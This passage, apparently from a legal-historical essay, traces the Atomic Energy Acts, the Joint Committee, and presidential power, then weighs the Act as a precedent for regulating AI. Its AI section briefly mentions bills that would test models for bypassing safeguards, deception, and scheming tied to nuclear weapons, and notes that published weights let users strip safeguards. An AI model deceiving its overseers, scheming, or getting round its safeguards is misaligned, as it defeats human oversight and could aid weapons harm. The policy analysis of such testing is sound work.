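The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) also gave the Commission conflicting duties. It declared a policy of using atomic energy to "strengthen free competition in private enterprise" and directed the Commission to encourage wide participation in the industry. It also made the Commission responsible for protecting the public from that industry's accidents. The Commission, which had mostly supervised itself and its contractors under the monopoly, now had to judge the safety of companies it was trying to attract.

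### The Joint Committee: watchdog and promoter

The 1946 Act required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could send bills to both chambers, which few joint committees can do. In 1954 the committee extended the duty to inform to the Defense Department, because so many weapons were leaving the Commission's custody. In 1958 it gave Congress sixty days to veto military agreements with other countries.

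The committee used these powers best in a dispute over American bombs in Europe. The United States had been preparing since 1957 to supply warheads to its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). The law did not let other countries possess them, and in 1958 defence officials had assured the committee that the nuclear parts would stay separate from aircraft and missiles. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander ordered allied strike forces onto alert with complete American weapons already on their planes and missiles. The procedures took effect in July, and nobody had told the committee beforehand.

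The Defense Department argued that the weapons were still in American custody as long as taking one without permission would require an "act of force." For example, an American guard might hold a part the bomb needed to explode. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought loading a bomb onto an ally's aircraft already amounted to joint possession. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat in the House, would accept a loaded plane on the ground but not in the air.

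Holifield led a subcommittee around the European bases in late 1960. In its report, the subcommittee accused the State and Defense Departments of defying the intent of the law and complained of secret agreements that bypassed Congress. The members wrote that a department was not obeying its duty to inform if it "fails to furnish information until after the Committee requests it". They also recommended fitting every weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code. President John Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962, which restored some of the protection that civilian custody had once given.

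The Department of Defense concluded in its own history that the committee had fulfilled its role as a watchdog. This is good evidence, since the department was itself subject to the committee's scrutiny. But the report was secret, so voters could not judge the alert procedures or the committee's response to them. Most members of Congress depended on the committee's eighteen members, much as their predecessors had depended on the leaders who vouched for the Manhattan Project's budget.

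There is also a good case that the committee promoted atomic energy. It pushed for the hydrogen bomb and for larger weapons plants. It insisted that the Commission produce a five-year plan for power reactors, and its Democrats later tried to make the government build more of them. In 1957 it secured the Price–Anderson Act, which capped total damages after a reactor accident at $560 million, with the government covering most of that sum. Members often served for decades and came to identify with the programme they oversaw.

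The committee both pressed for reactor safety and protected the industry, as the case of a reactor near Detroit showed. In 1956 the Commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure that the proposed Fermi breeder reactor, which would make more fuel than it consumed, could run safely at its site. The Commission gave the company a construction permit anyway and withheld the report. Anderson and Holifield protested, and the following year Congress required the advisers to review every power reactor and publish their findings. The Price–Anderson Act, which contained this requirement, also limited the industry's liability. In 1966 part of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted, but no one was injured.

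The Joint Committee was most effective when the executive branch was hiding something from it. It had a legal right to the information, a staff that could understand it and a strong dislike of being misled, which made it harder for the Commission to hide its mistakes. The committee was much less likely to ask whether the country was building too many bombs or reactors, because most of its members wanted more and it often shared the Commission's enthusiasm. Secrecy also kept less enthusiastic people out of the argument.

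### Why Congress abolished both bodies

Utilities ordered reactors in large numbers from the mid-1960s, and the Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating them became harder to defend. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that its procedures for weighing environmental damage from nuclear plants, including Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, fell well short of what the law required. At long hearings that began in 1972, some of the Commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as it assumed. Critics could plausibly say that an agency with a duty to promote reactors was reluctant to find fault with them. *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a law journal article written soon after the Commission was broken up, treats criticism of the Commission as the motive for abolishing it.

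The oil embargo of October 1973 was another reason to split the Commission. President Richard Nixon wanted one agency to run research on every kind of energy, and the Commission's laboratories were the obvious base for it. But an agency promoting coal, solar and nuclear power had no good reason to license reactors as well. The Senate committee's report on its version of the bill justified the research agency and the separate regulator in different sections.

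The embargo probably explains the timing better than the conflict does, because critics had complained about the conflict since the 1950s. Holifield sponsored the House bill, according to *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a White House memorandum to President Gerald Ford. He had defended nuclear power for most of his career, so he probably did not mean the bill as a punishment. An independent regulator could also help the industry by making safety approvals more credible.

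Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and the weapons laboratories and factories; the latter agency became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The armed forces had held the finished bombs for years by then, but civilians still designed and made them.

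The Joint Committee lasted less than three years after the Commission ended. Congress had created it to oversee one agency, but that agency's work now overlapped with the work of several other committees, and they wanted a share of it. Holifield and other senior members had retired. Environmentalists and younger members of Congress regarded the committee as the nuclear industry's protector. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power to handle bills, and in February the Senate divided its share of the work among other committees. A law formally abolished the Joint Committee in September 1977.

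Nuclear power now came before committees that also dealt with the environment, commerce and other sources of energy, so its critics had more places to be heard. Congress no longer had a single group of members who knew the whole subject, from uranium mines to warheads. The agencies that succeeded the Commission still had to keep Congress informed, but they now had to inform every committee that handled part of the subject.

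## What the statute did that executive action could not

Congress had to pass laws to abolish the Commission and the Joint Committee, because a law had created them. Truman could have made some of the other arrangements of 1946 by himself. He controlled atomic energy without a new law for most of a year while Congress debated one, and his actions in that time show roughly how far a President could go alone.

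### What Truman did while Congress debated

The government published the Smyth report in August 1945, before Congress had received an atomic energy bill. Foreign governments soon had copies, so neither Congress nor a later President could undo the disclosure.

Truman also left the Army in charge, and Groves supported research as well as guarding the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947) lists what the agency inherited from the Manhattan District. Argonne National Laboratory in Chicago had a board representing 25 midwestern universities and research institutions. Nine eastern universities were to run Brookhaven, a second research centre being built on Long Island. Monsanto and General Electric were leading a programme to produce electricity from nuclear fuel, and the Army had been distributing radioactive isotopes to outside institutions since the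 summer of 1946. McMahon's supporters wanted a civilian commission to do much the same work.

On 15 November 1945 Truman signed a declaration with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. It called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy and promised to share industrial information once safeguards existed. That promise was political, and Congress could override it. Congress kept almost the same wording in the Act's statement of purposes, but barred any exchange until Congress, rather than the president, declared the safeguards effective.

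In January 1946 Truman approved a plan to explode atomic bombs among a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Navy moved the atoll's 167 inhabitants to another island in March. Truman then postponed the tests by six weeks, officially so that members of Congress could watch. The first bomb went off on 1 July and the second on 25 July, the date of the conference report on the atomic energy bill. Congress passed a resolution allowing the Navy to use its ships as targets but did not vote on whether to explode the bombs, two of the very few the country had.

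The government owned the information, the plants and the bombs, and the Constitution lets the President command the armed forces and negotiate with other countries. None of these decisions took property from private Americans or forbade them to do anything. The Bikinians lost the most, and they were not American citizens and had no one to speak for them in Congress.

### What the delay cost

Truman had blamed the loss of staff on uncertain policy, and Groves had blamed it partly on poor housing. Harold Urey gave another reason in Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world*, saying that scientists were going "where they can work with less heckling" and without having to pass armed guards. A quick law of the kind the War Department wanted would have settled the policy but probably kept the guards. Many of the scientists also had university posts waiting for them. The delay therefore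 explains some of the losses, but how many is unknown.

The losses mattered, since in April 1947 the country still had no team that could assemble a bomb. But Congress was responsible for only part of the delay. Truman took until 28 October 1946 to name the commissioners, who first met on 13 November and took over the plants on 1 January 1947. About a third of the fifteen months between his message to Congress and the handover came after he signed the Act.

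The delay seems to have done little to weaken control over private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission reported in January 1947 that the Office of Temporary Controls was still enforcing the War Production Board's wartime restrictions on uranium. Those restrictions covered the gap until the Commission had its own rules, but they were temporary and could not have served as a permanent policy.

### The steel seizure case

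The best-known legal test of what a President may do alone came six years after the Act. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. He reported this to Congress and offered to accept its decision, but Congress did nothing. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a similar power to seize plants.

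Judges now rely mainly on a separate opinion in the case by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a President's power depends on what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised the act, the President's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has been silent, the act falls in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events.
- If the act goes against the will of Congress, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution puts beyond the reach of Congress.

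In October 1945, Congress had not yet legislated on the ownership of plutonium. If Truman had declared by executive order that all plutonium made in the United States belonged to the government, whoever made it, the order would have fallen in what Justice Jackson later called the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills suggests that he would have lost, because that order also claimed private property.

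Truman's lawyers could not have known this in 1945. Roosevelt had seized an aircraft factory in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war. Nobody outside the atomic project had any plutonium, so Truman could perhaps have announced a government monopoly and kept it for years before anyone had a reason to sue. But a company thinking of building a reactor would not have known whether the monopoly was lawful.

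### Six functions of the Act

An order could have done part of the work of most of the Act's main provisions:

| Function | What Truman could have done by order | What needed a law |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Dismiss officials who broke secrecy and hold contractors to their agreements | Imprison private citizens for new offences |
| Ownership | Keep the government's fissionable material and, with money from Congress, buy more | Give the government title to whatever private people might make |
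| Patents | Use patented inventions for government work and leave the owners to sue for payment | Revoke patents and refuse new ones |
| Commissioners | Ask a board of civilians to advise him or supervise the work | Create permanent offices with fixed terms and limits on removal |
| Courts | Let people appeal to a higher official | Give courts the power to hear appeals |
| Congress | Brief members when he chose | Require the Commission to keep a committee informed |

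An executive order on atomic secrecy could not by itself have sent civilians to prison for disobeying it. Roosevelt had faced the same limitation in his treatment of Japanese Americans. In February 1942 he issued an order that let the Army exclude people from large areas of the West Coast. Civilians who stayed could not be imprisoned under the order alone, so Congress made disobedience a crime a month later.

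The 1946 Act's real innovation in the law on spying was to make it a crime to pass on a privately made discovery that no government office had ever classified. Its death penalty was less of a change, since the Espionage Act of 1917 already allowed one in wartime, and the judge could impose it alone. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were convicted under the Espionage Act of conspiring to pass secrets, including atomic ones, to the Soviet Union, and the government executed them in 1953. Two days before the execution, Justice William Douglas halted it because the 1946 Act allowed a death sentence only if the jury recommended one, and the Rosenbergs' jury had not. The full Court overruled him because the Rosenbergs' main acts dated from the war and section 10(b)(6) of the 1946 Act had left other applicable laws in force.

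Section 5, on ownership, took almost nothing from anyone in 1946, because the government already owned nearly all the fissionable material, but it also covered what companies might make later. The Army did not need section 11, on patents, to use private inventions. A 1910 law already let the government use any patented invention and left the owner to sue for compensation. But a President cannot cancel a patent, which is a right Congress grants through the patent laws. He also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so he could not have promised compensation on his own authority.

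The Constitution requires federal offices to be established by law, except for the few it creates itself. A President can ask private citizens to serve on a board and promise not to dismiss them, but he can change his mind. The Act's protection for commissioners was weak at first, because the terms of all five original members ended together two years after Truman signed it, and the President and Senate could then replace everyone. Staggered five-year terms came later.

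Section 14 immediately subjected the Commission to the court-review rules of the Administrative Procedure Act, a June 1946 law on how agencies make decisions. Those rules would have taken effect in September anyway. The appeals created by the Atomic Energy Act itself were mostly about money, and judges had to accept the Commission's factual findings on awards and royalties if substantial evidence supported them. People could challenge some government actions in court without a special provision in a statute, as the steel companies did in 1952.

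The House and Senate could have created a joint committee without the Act, as Vandenberg had proposed in September 1945. But they needed a law to require the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee later used this requirement against officials who hid things from it.

### Executive Order 9816

As Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in a note on its own history, the Act did not itself transfer the Manhattan District's property to the Commission; Truman did that by executive order. But section 9 of the Act required him to "direct the transfer", so he could choose the date and the details but could not refuse.

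The Truman Library's text of *Executive Order 9816* cites the Act as part of its authority and repeats section 9's list of property almost word for word. The order moved the civilian staff to the Commission and left soldiers available until the Commission and the armed services agreed otherwise. If the Commission objected to the Secretary of War keeping something, the President would decide. The order also let the Commission use the Secretary's wartime powers over the contracts it inherited. In Jackson's terms, this was presidential power at its greatest because Congress had told Truman to act.

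Truman could probably have issued a similar order in late 1945 under the First War Powers Act, putting civilians in charge of Los Alamos a year earlier. But that law applied to matters connected with the war, which was already over in practice, and it required functions to return to their old agencies when the power ended. Unless Congress acted, the Army would have regained control of atomic energy.

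The government continued to rely on wartime powers for a time after the new law passed. In February 1947 Truman used the First War Powers Act to give the Atomic Energy Commission further functions, as the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9829* records. The Commission was still reviewing the Manhattan District's arrangements, which had rested "largely upon the wartime powers of the President", to adapt them to peacetime. It kept the District's security measures in full force and told the staff to carry on as before. It made Colonel Nichols, who had run the District, its acting deputy general manager. Civilians were now legally responsible, but daily life at Oak Ridge must have changed very little that winter.

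### What the long debate added

These legal effects required Congress to pass a law, but not to debate it at length. The May–Johnson bill would also have created crimes and a permanent agency if the House and Senate had passed it after a single day of hearings. Any justification for the long debate therefore has to rest on other grounds.

The Senate committee's work is the best evidence that Congress learned something. Millikin, for example, mastered the patent rules well enough to win over the House's negotiators. Truman also wrote in his February letter, which the Truman Library reproduces, that the hearings had "aided the people in obtaining a clearer insight". He was being polite to a chairman whose help he needed, but his recommendations had become much more specific since October.

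The knowledge did not spread far beyond the committee, as Dewey Short's confusion in the House debate showed. Even the well-informed senators did not know about the Quebec agreement or the size of the stockpile. A longer debate would not have informed them, because the executive branch was withholding these facts.

Delay and public protest defeated the War Department's May–Johnson bill and narrowed Vandenberg's amendment. If Truman could have settled the matter by order in October 1945, he would very likely have signed something close to May–Johnson, which he supported at the time. He changed his mind partly because of Snyder's criticism from within the White House, so a President acting alone might also have corrected the mistake. But Snyder was objecting to a bill that was already in trouble, and an order already in effect would have been harder to withdraw.

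The long public debate also made parts of the law worse for the scientists, because events during it influenced the bill. By July 1946 McMahon's bill had lost its protection for basic science and gained a death penalty. Congress might have passed a more open law in December 1945, before the news from Ottawa, but it might equally have passed May–Johnson.

The statute gave the result legitimacy, and the people who had lost the argument accepted it. In October 1946, Secretary of War Patterson offered the commissioners his department's full cooperation and urged them to take over as soon as possible. Groves agreed to serve them as a consultant. The Republicans who won Congress that November attacked Lilienthal but kept the Act.

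This is good evidence of acceptance, but weaker evidence that the debate caused it. Army officers would normally have obeyed a presidential order too. Patterson had reason to hurry anyway, because he wanted to release his soldiers. The public had also approved the system without being allowed to know the most important facts about it, including the number of bombs.

Some of the Act lasted. Civilian agencies still make American nuclear weapons, and restricted data are still a legal category. Congress has changed the definition of restricted data much less than presidents have changed the rules for most other official secrets, which they have governed by executive order since 1951. Presidents replaced the main order in 1953, 1972, 1978, 1982, 1995 and 2009, sometimes to release more information and sometimes to release less.

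But the executive orders also show that a system without a statute can last for decades, even if its rules keep changing. Several parts of the 1946 law did not last as long. The ban on private power reactors ended after eight years, and Presidents moved the bombs back to the armed forces without any new law. Durability is also a doubtful benefit when the rule is bad. The secrecy rule stayed in force even though Congress never settled whether it could make a private scientist's own work secret from the moment of its creation.

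The debate left the President's control over the use of atomic weapons almost unchanged. The President and the Bomb notes that people often cite the 1946 Act as the only statutory basis for the President's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although it contains nothing about their use. Section 6 covers who makes the weapons and who holds them. Congress had argued for months about whether a military officer could sit on the Commission, but it left the question of who could order the bomb's use to the executive branch. In September 1948 the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the President, approved NSC-30, a secret policy paper that left the decision to him.

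### Decisions made in advance

Congress admitted in section 1 that the field involved "unknown factors" and that it would have to revise the law. In three places it also specified what should happen if a particular event occurred.

| Section | Event | Who decided that it had happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(b) | A civilian use becomes practical | The Commission | Licensing can begin after a report to Congress and a wait, unless a new law forbids it |
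| 8 | A treaty or other international agreement takes effect | The Senate had to approve a treaty; Congress had to approve any other agreement | The agreement overrides any conflicting part of the Act |
| 10(a)(1) | International safeguards become effective | Congress, by joint resolution | The ban on exchanging industrial information ends |

If Congress did nothing, section 7(b) allowed licensing to go ahead, while section 10(a)(1) kept the ban on sharing secrets abroad in place. Members who thought a civilian industry should normally be allowed to start, but that secrets should normally stay in the country, could reasonably support both clauses.

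Section 8, the boldest of the three, provided that a future international agreement on atomic energy would override any conflicting part of the Act or action of the Commission. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, had proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity. Such an authority could not have operated in the United States if the Commission remained the sole owner of American plutonium. With Section 8 in place, other governments had less reason to fear that American law would block an agreement. In American courts a newer treaty usually prevails over an older statute anyway, but only if judges can apply the treaty directly, and Section 8 removed that doubt.

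None of the clauses worked as Congress had planned. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's proposal, so there was no international control agreement for section 8 to apply to. Congress rewrote section 7 before the Commission had licensed a power station under it. Congress also eased the ban on exchanges without ever declaring that safeguards were effective.

Section 10(a)(1) had the same weakness as the report-and-wait rule, because it depended on somebody announcing that the event had happened. A member of Congress who voted that the world was safe enough for sharing would have taken the blame if that proved wrong. Neither clause set a deadline for reconsidering the question.

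### What would survive in court today

The Supreme Court has since changed the law on two devices that Congress often used to control agencies. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a law that let either chamber cancel an immigration decision by itself. Officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country, and the House had voted to reverse them. The Court ruled seven to two that the House could not do so, because when Congress acts to change a person's legal rights, both chambers must pass the measure and present it to the President.

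Section 7(b) would be valid under the rule in *Chadha*, because it gave Congress time to pass a law but no power to block a licence without one. The majority in that case distinguished this kind of report-and-wait provision, which the Court had accepted in 1941, from the legislative veto it struck down. Section 10(a)(1) would also be valid, since a joint resolution goes to the President for signature or veto like a bill.

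The legal effect of Section 8 is a little less certain. A treaty that the Senate approves and the President ratifies follows the Constitution's procedure. For other agreements, the section required approval by Congress but did not specify how. An agreement that Congress approved by an ordinary law could override the Act. But if the two chambers approved it by a resolution that never went to the President, a court would probably not let it override the Act.

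A 1958 addition to atomic law did have the defect that the Court condemned in *Chadha*. It let Congress stop military agreements with other countries by a resolution that the President could not veto. After the decision, Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

The commissioners' job protection would not survive. The 1946 Act let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had used the same words for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and the Supreme Court had upheld them in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. That ruling gave Congress good reason in 1946 to think the clause was valid, although the new commission manufactured bombs and was not much like the FTC.

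The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Donald Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of anything on the statute's list. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the President must be able to remove at will officers who exercise his power, because otherwise he cannot answer to the public for what they do. He found that the FTC exercised executive power when it made binding rules, enforced laws against businesses and sued in federal court.

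The Atomic Energy Commission had broader executive powers than that. It issued licences and regulations, took property and ran weapons plants. The Court has recognised only one exception for a major agency, and it would not cover the commission. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the justices upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing its "distinct historical tradition". Atomic energy had no comparable tradition in 1946.

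Roberts's argument about accountability resembles the one the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists made against the May–Johnson bill, which also restricted the President's power to remove commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the history is far less clear than the majority believed and that the ruling upsets more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

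If a court had struck out the removal clause, Section 20 would have kept the rest of the 1946 Act in force. Weapons policy would probably have changed little, since the President already decided how many bombs to make and who held them. Truman overruled three commissioners on the hydrogen bomb without dismissing any of them. Protection from removal mattered more for decisions that the Act left to the Commission, such as which companies received licences and which information scientists could publish. A commissioner whom the President could dismiss at any time would have found it harder to refuse a licence to a company the President favoured.

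The issue has practical consequences for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Atomic Energy Commission's successor in licensing. Its members have the same statutory protection from removal, but Trump removed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause that the statute recognises.

Congress can still limit a President's influence over a commission by other means. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a supermajority requirement. The 1946 Act required Senate confirmation and a quorum of three, and the 1951 amendment required a unanimous vote before the Commission could share restricted data abroad. These rules can slow or stop a decision, but they do not protect members from dismissal if they vote against the President.

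Congress could also take powers back from agencies it had expected to be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that the President would probably veto such a law, so Congress might need two-thirds of each chamber to pass it.

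## The Act as a precedent for artificial intelligence, 2023–2026

People who compare artificial intelligence (AI) with atomic energy are usually thinking of the bomb or the project that built it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others have looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Fewer people cite the Atomic Energy Act, and they want very different things from it.

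Marshall Herskovitz, a film and television producer, cites the Act as an argument for public control. In Berger's *Who should hold the keys?* (2026), Herskovitz complains that AI companies released their tools to the public with nothing in between. He says private companies also did much of the atomic building, but under federal control, and the country still led the world. This fairly describes General Electric's role at Hanford, but the government owned Hanford and could have hired someone else to run it, whereas AI companies own their models and data centres.

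In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argue that a country facing a powerful rival needs one clear set of federal rules that encourages commercial development. They prefer the 1954 revision of the Act, which opened the industry to private companies, and credit it with providing such rules. The 1954 Act is an awkward example, because one of the main complaints against the Commission before Congress broke it up in 1974 was that it had to both promote the industry and regulate it.

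### Classifying AI research

The most detailed legal argument based on the Act concerns secrecy. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies that Congress might adopt against dangerous AI. The first, "approval regulation", would require a company to show that a model was safe before releasing it. The second, a classification scheme, would let the government keep AI research secret, including research done outside the government. Mark and Scher, who work at organisations concerned with AI risk, compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for classifying AI research.

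Under the proposal, Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, and anyone who published it would face consequences like those for publishing other secrets. The effect would depend heavily on whether research became secret only when an official classified it or was secret from the moment it was created, as in 1946. A graduate student with an idea for training models more cheaply could publish under the first rule until someone objected, but under the second would have to guess whether the idea was already secret.

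Mark and Scher conclude that only Congress could set up either policy. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. Private investment in AI, one measure of its economic significance, passed $100 billion in 2024. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military supply, to make companies report on their most capable models. Mark and Scher think a law meant to increase supplies is a poor basis for restricting anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had tested it in court.

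Free speech is the harder problem. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat a ban on publishing research as a classic prior restraint, which is presumed unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the government would have more freedom to restrict a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Weights instruct a computer, and people cannot read them as they would a paper or even a program.

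The nearest precedent is a weak one, Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only machines read. Like the fights over restricted data, the dispute ended without a binding answer, before the Supreme Court could consider it.

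A paper on AI would probably be harder to suppress than the hydrogen bomb article of 1979. Judge Warren could foresee how a government might use a bomb design. A more efficient training method might contribute to a disaster only after other people had used it to build a model, released the model, and then misused or lost control of it, so the harm might not count as "immediate."

It would also be hard to define which AI information to restrict. The 1946 definition of restricted data was very broad, but it was tied to fission, and a physicist generally knew whether an experiment involved fission. In AI, the same mathematics may underlie both a dangerous model and a translation program. Congress was also preserving secrecy in 1946, since nearly everything in the restricted category was already secret, whereas much AI research has already been published.

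Mark and Scher suggest that atomic secrecy may have succeeded indirectly, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group has been widely reported to have one. The difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium explains this at least as well. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI has much lower physical barriers, and that secrecy would be very difficult to enforce when people can share research and start developing AI on the same personal computer.

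### Does atomic law already cover AI?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government may not need a new law to cover chatbots that explain how to build nuclear weapons. Restricted data can include information that no official has ever seen. If a chatbot works out how to build a nuclear weapon and tells a user, its answer may therefore be restricted data, even if every fact in it came from a public source. The government argued similarly in the *Progressive* case that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time.

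Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton, distinguish between ways of releasing a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only a particular answer would be secret. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. If nuclear secrets can be retrieved from those weights, the weights, or some part of them, might have been restricted data since training. Zhang and Henderson give a sense of how capable a model would have to be by citing John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information.

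The Act punishes someone who communicates restricted data only if that person intends harm or has reason to expect it. Zhang and Henderson think a company's own warnings could count as such a reason. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that models were substantially closer to posing real nuclear, biological and chemical risks. A court might accept this argument, but that would give companies that fear prosecution an incentive to stop looking for such risks, or at least to stop publishing what they find.

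The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while Biden's order was in force, is much less optimistic about using the Act. It describes how the Energy Department could try to do so by declaring in a regulation that any model failing certain safety tests was likely to produce restricted data, and then requiring its developer to get a permit under the existing system for access to such data. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop developers who refused.

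The memorandum rates this as "somewhat unlikely" and ranks the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising laws it surveys, behind the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. One obstacle is the First Amendment. Another is that the government would have to show in advance that a laboratory had reason to believe someone would use its model to harm the United States. The institute concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI would need new legislation.

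The two analyses are partly compatible, since one mostly concerns a particular dangerous answer and the other a licensing system for whole models. The institute's argument is stronger on licensing. Using a 1954 law on nuclear secrets to control a general-purpose model because of one subject its answers might cover would stretch the law, and after *West Virginia v. EPA* a court would probably ask where Congress had authorized that.

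Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Act might displace state laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons that their models helped create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that federal law may already have exclusive control over nuclear information, partly because the Act has no clause preserving state law.

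That goes somewhat too far, because a 1959 amendment preserves state rules that serve purposes other than protection from radiation. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023) explains that the Supreme Court has barred states from regulating radiological safety but let them decide questions such as whether they need a nuclear plant and what it would cost. In 1984 the Court also ruled that federal law did not prevent a jury from awarding damages under Oklahoma law for plutonium contamination. A state law that required AI companies to suppress particular nuclear facts would therefore be vulnerable, while one that made them pay for deaths might survive. In any case, the Atomic Energy Act would not affect provisions on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

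### The ATOMIC Act

On 27 July 2026, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would set up a programme to test what information AI models contain. The testing would take place in the Energy Department's national laboratories, several of which descend from the Manhattan Project.

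*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the programme. Laboratory staff would test whether a model generated sensitive nuclear information, bypassed its safeguards, behaved deceptively or acted unpredictably when the stakes were high. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the government would have to protect their trade secrets. The department would report to Congress within a year, advise whether further legislation was needed, and update the report annually until the programme ended after seven years.

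Deseret News' *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) lists what would count as an "AI nuclear incident":

- generating information or help likely to serve someone in unlawfully making, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- generating restricted data
- losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gaining unauthorised access to such a system or interfering with it
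- scheming behaviour by an AI that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

The second item takes its central term from the 1946 Act. It also gives the national laboratories an advantage over the companies as testers. The imaginary chemist of 1947 could not find out which ideas were secret without talking to someone who had a clearance, and an AI company without cleared staff has the same trouble judging its model's answers. A weapons designer at Los Alamos can tell whether an answer is right. But a positive result would raise Zhang and Henderson's question of whether the model itself had become a secret, and by then the company might have millions of users.

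Accounts of the bill's thresholds differ slightly. The sponsors say it applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a company could qualify either by spending that much or by using more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second. "Per second" is almost certainly a mistake, because the threshold is supposed to measure the total computing used to train a model. The newspaper names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as companies that have probably used that much computing.

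The ATOMIC Act would be a much weaker law than its namesake. Deseret News reports that laboratories would test models before public release, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to stop a release. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the newspaper that testing was "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. The report-and-wait rule of 1946 kept companies waiting while Congress considered a report, but the ATOMIC Act would let them carry on while reports were delivered.

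An earlier Senate bill, *S. 2938* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have gone further. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025 to create a similar programme in the Energy Department. According to PolicySoup's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, which could include code, weights and training data. They could not deploy an advanced system unless they complied.

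Neither bill has got far. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reports that the ATOMIC Act went to the House Science Committee, and that its programme would be run by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. In early August AIP's tracker of science bills listed Jacobs as the bill's only co-sponsor and showed no action after introduction. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

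### A Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI

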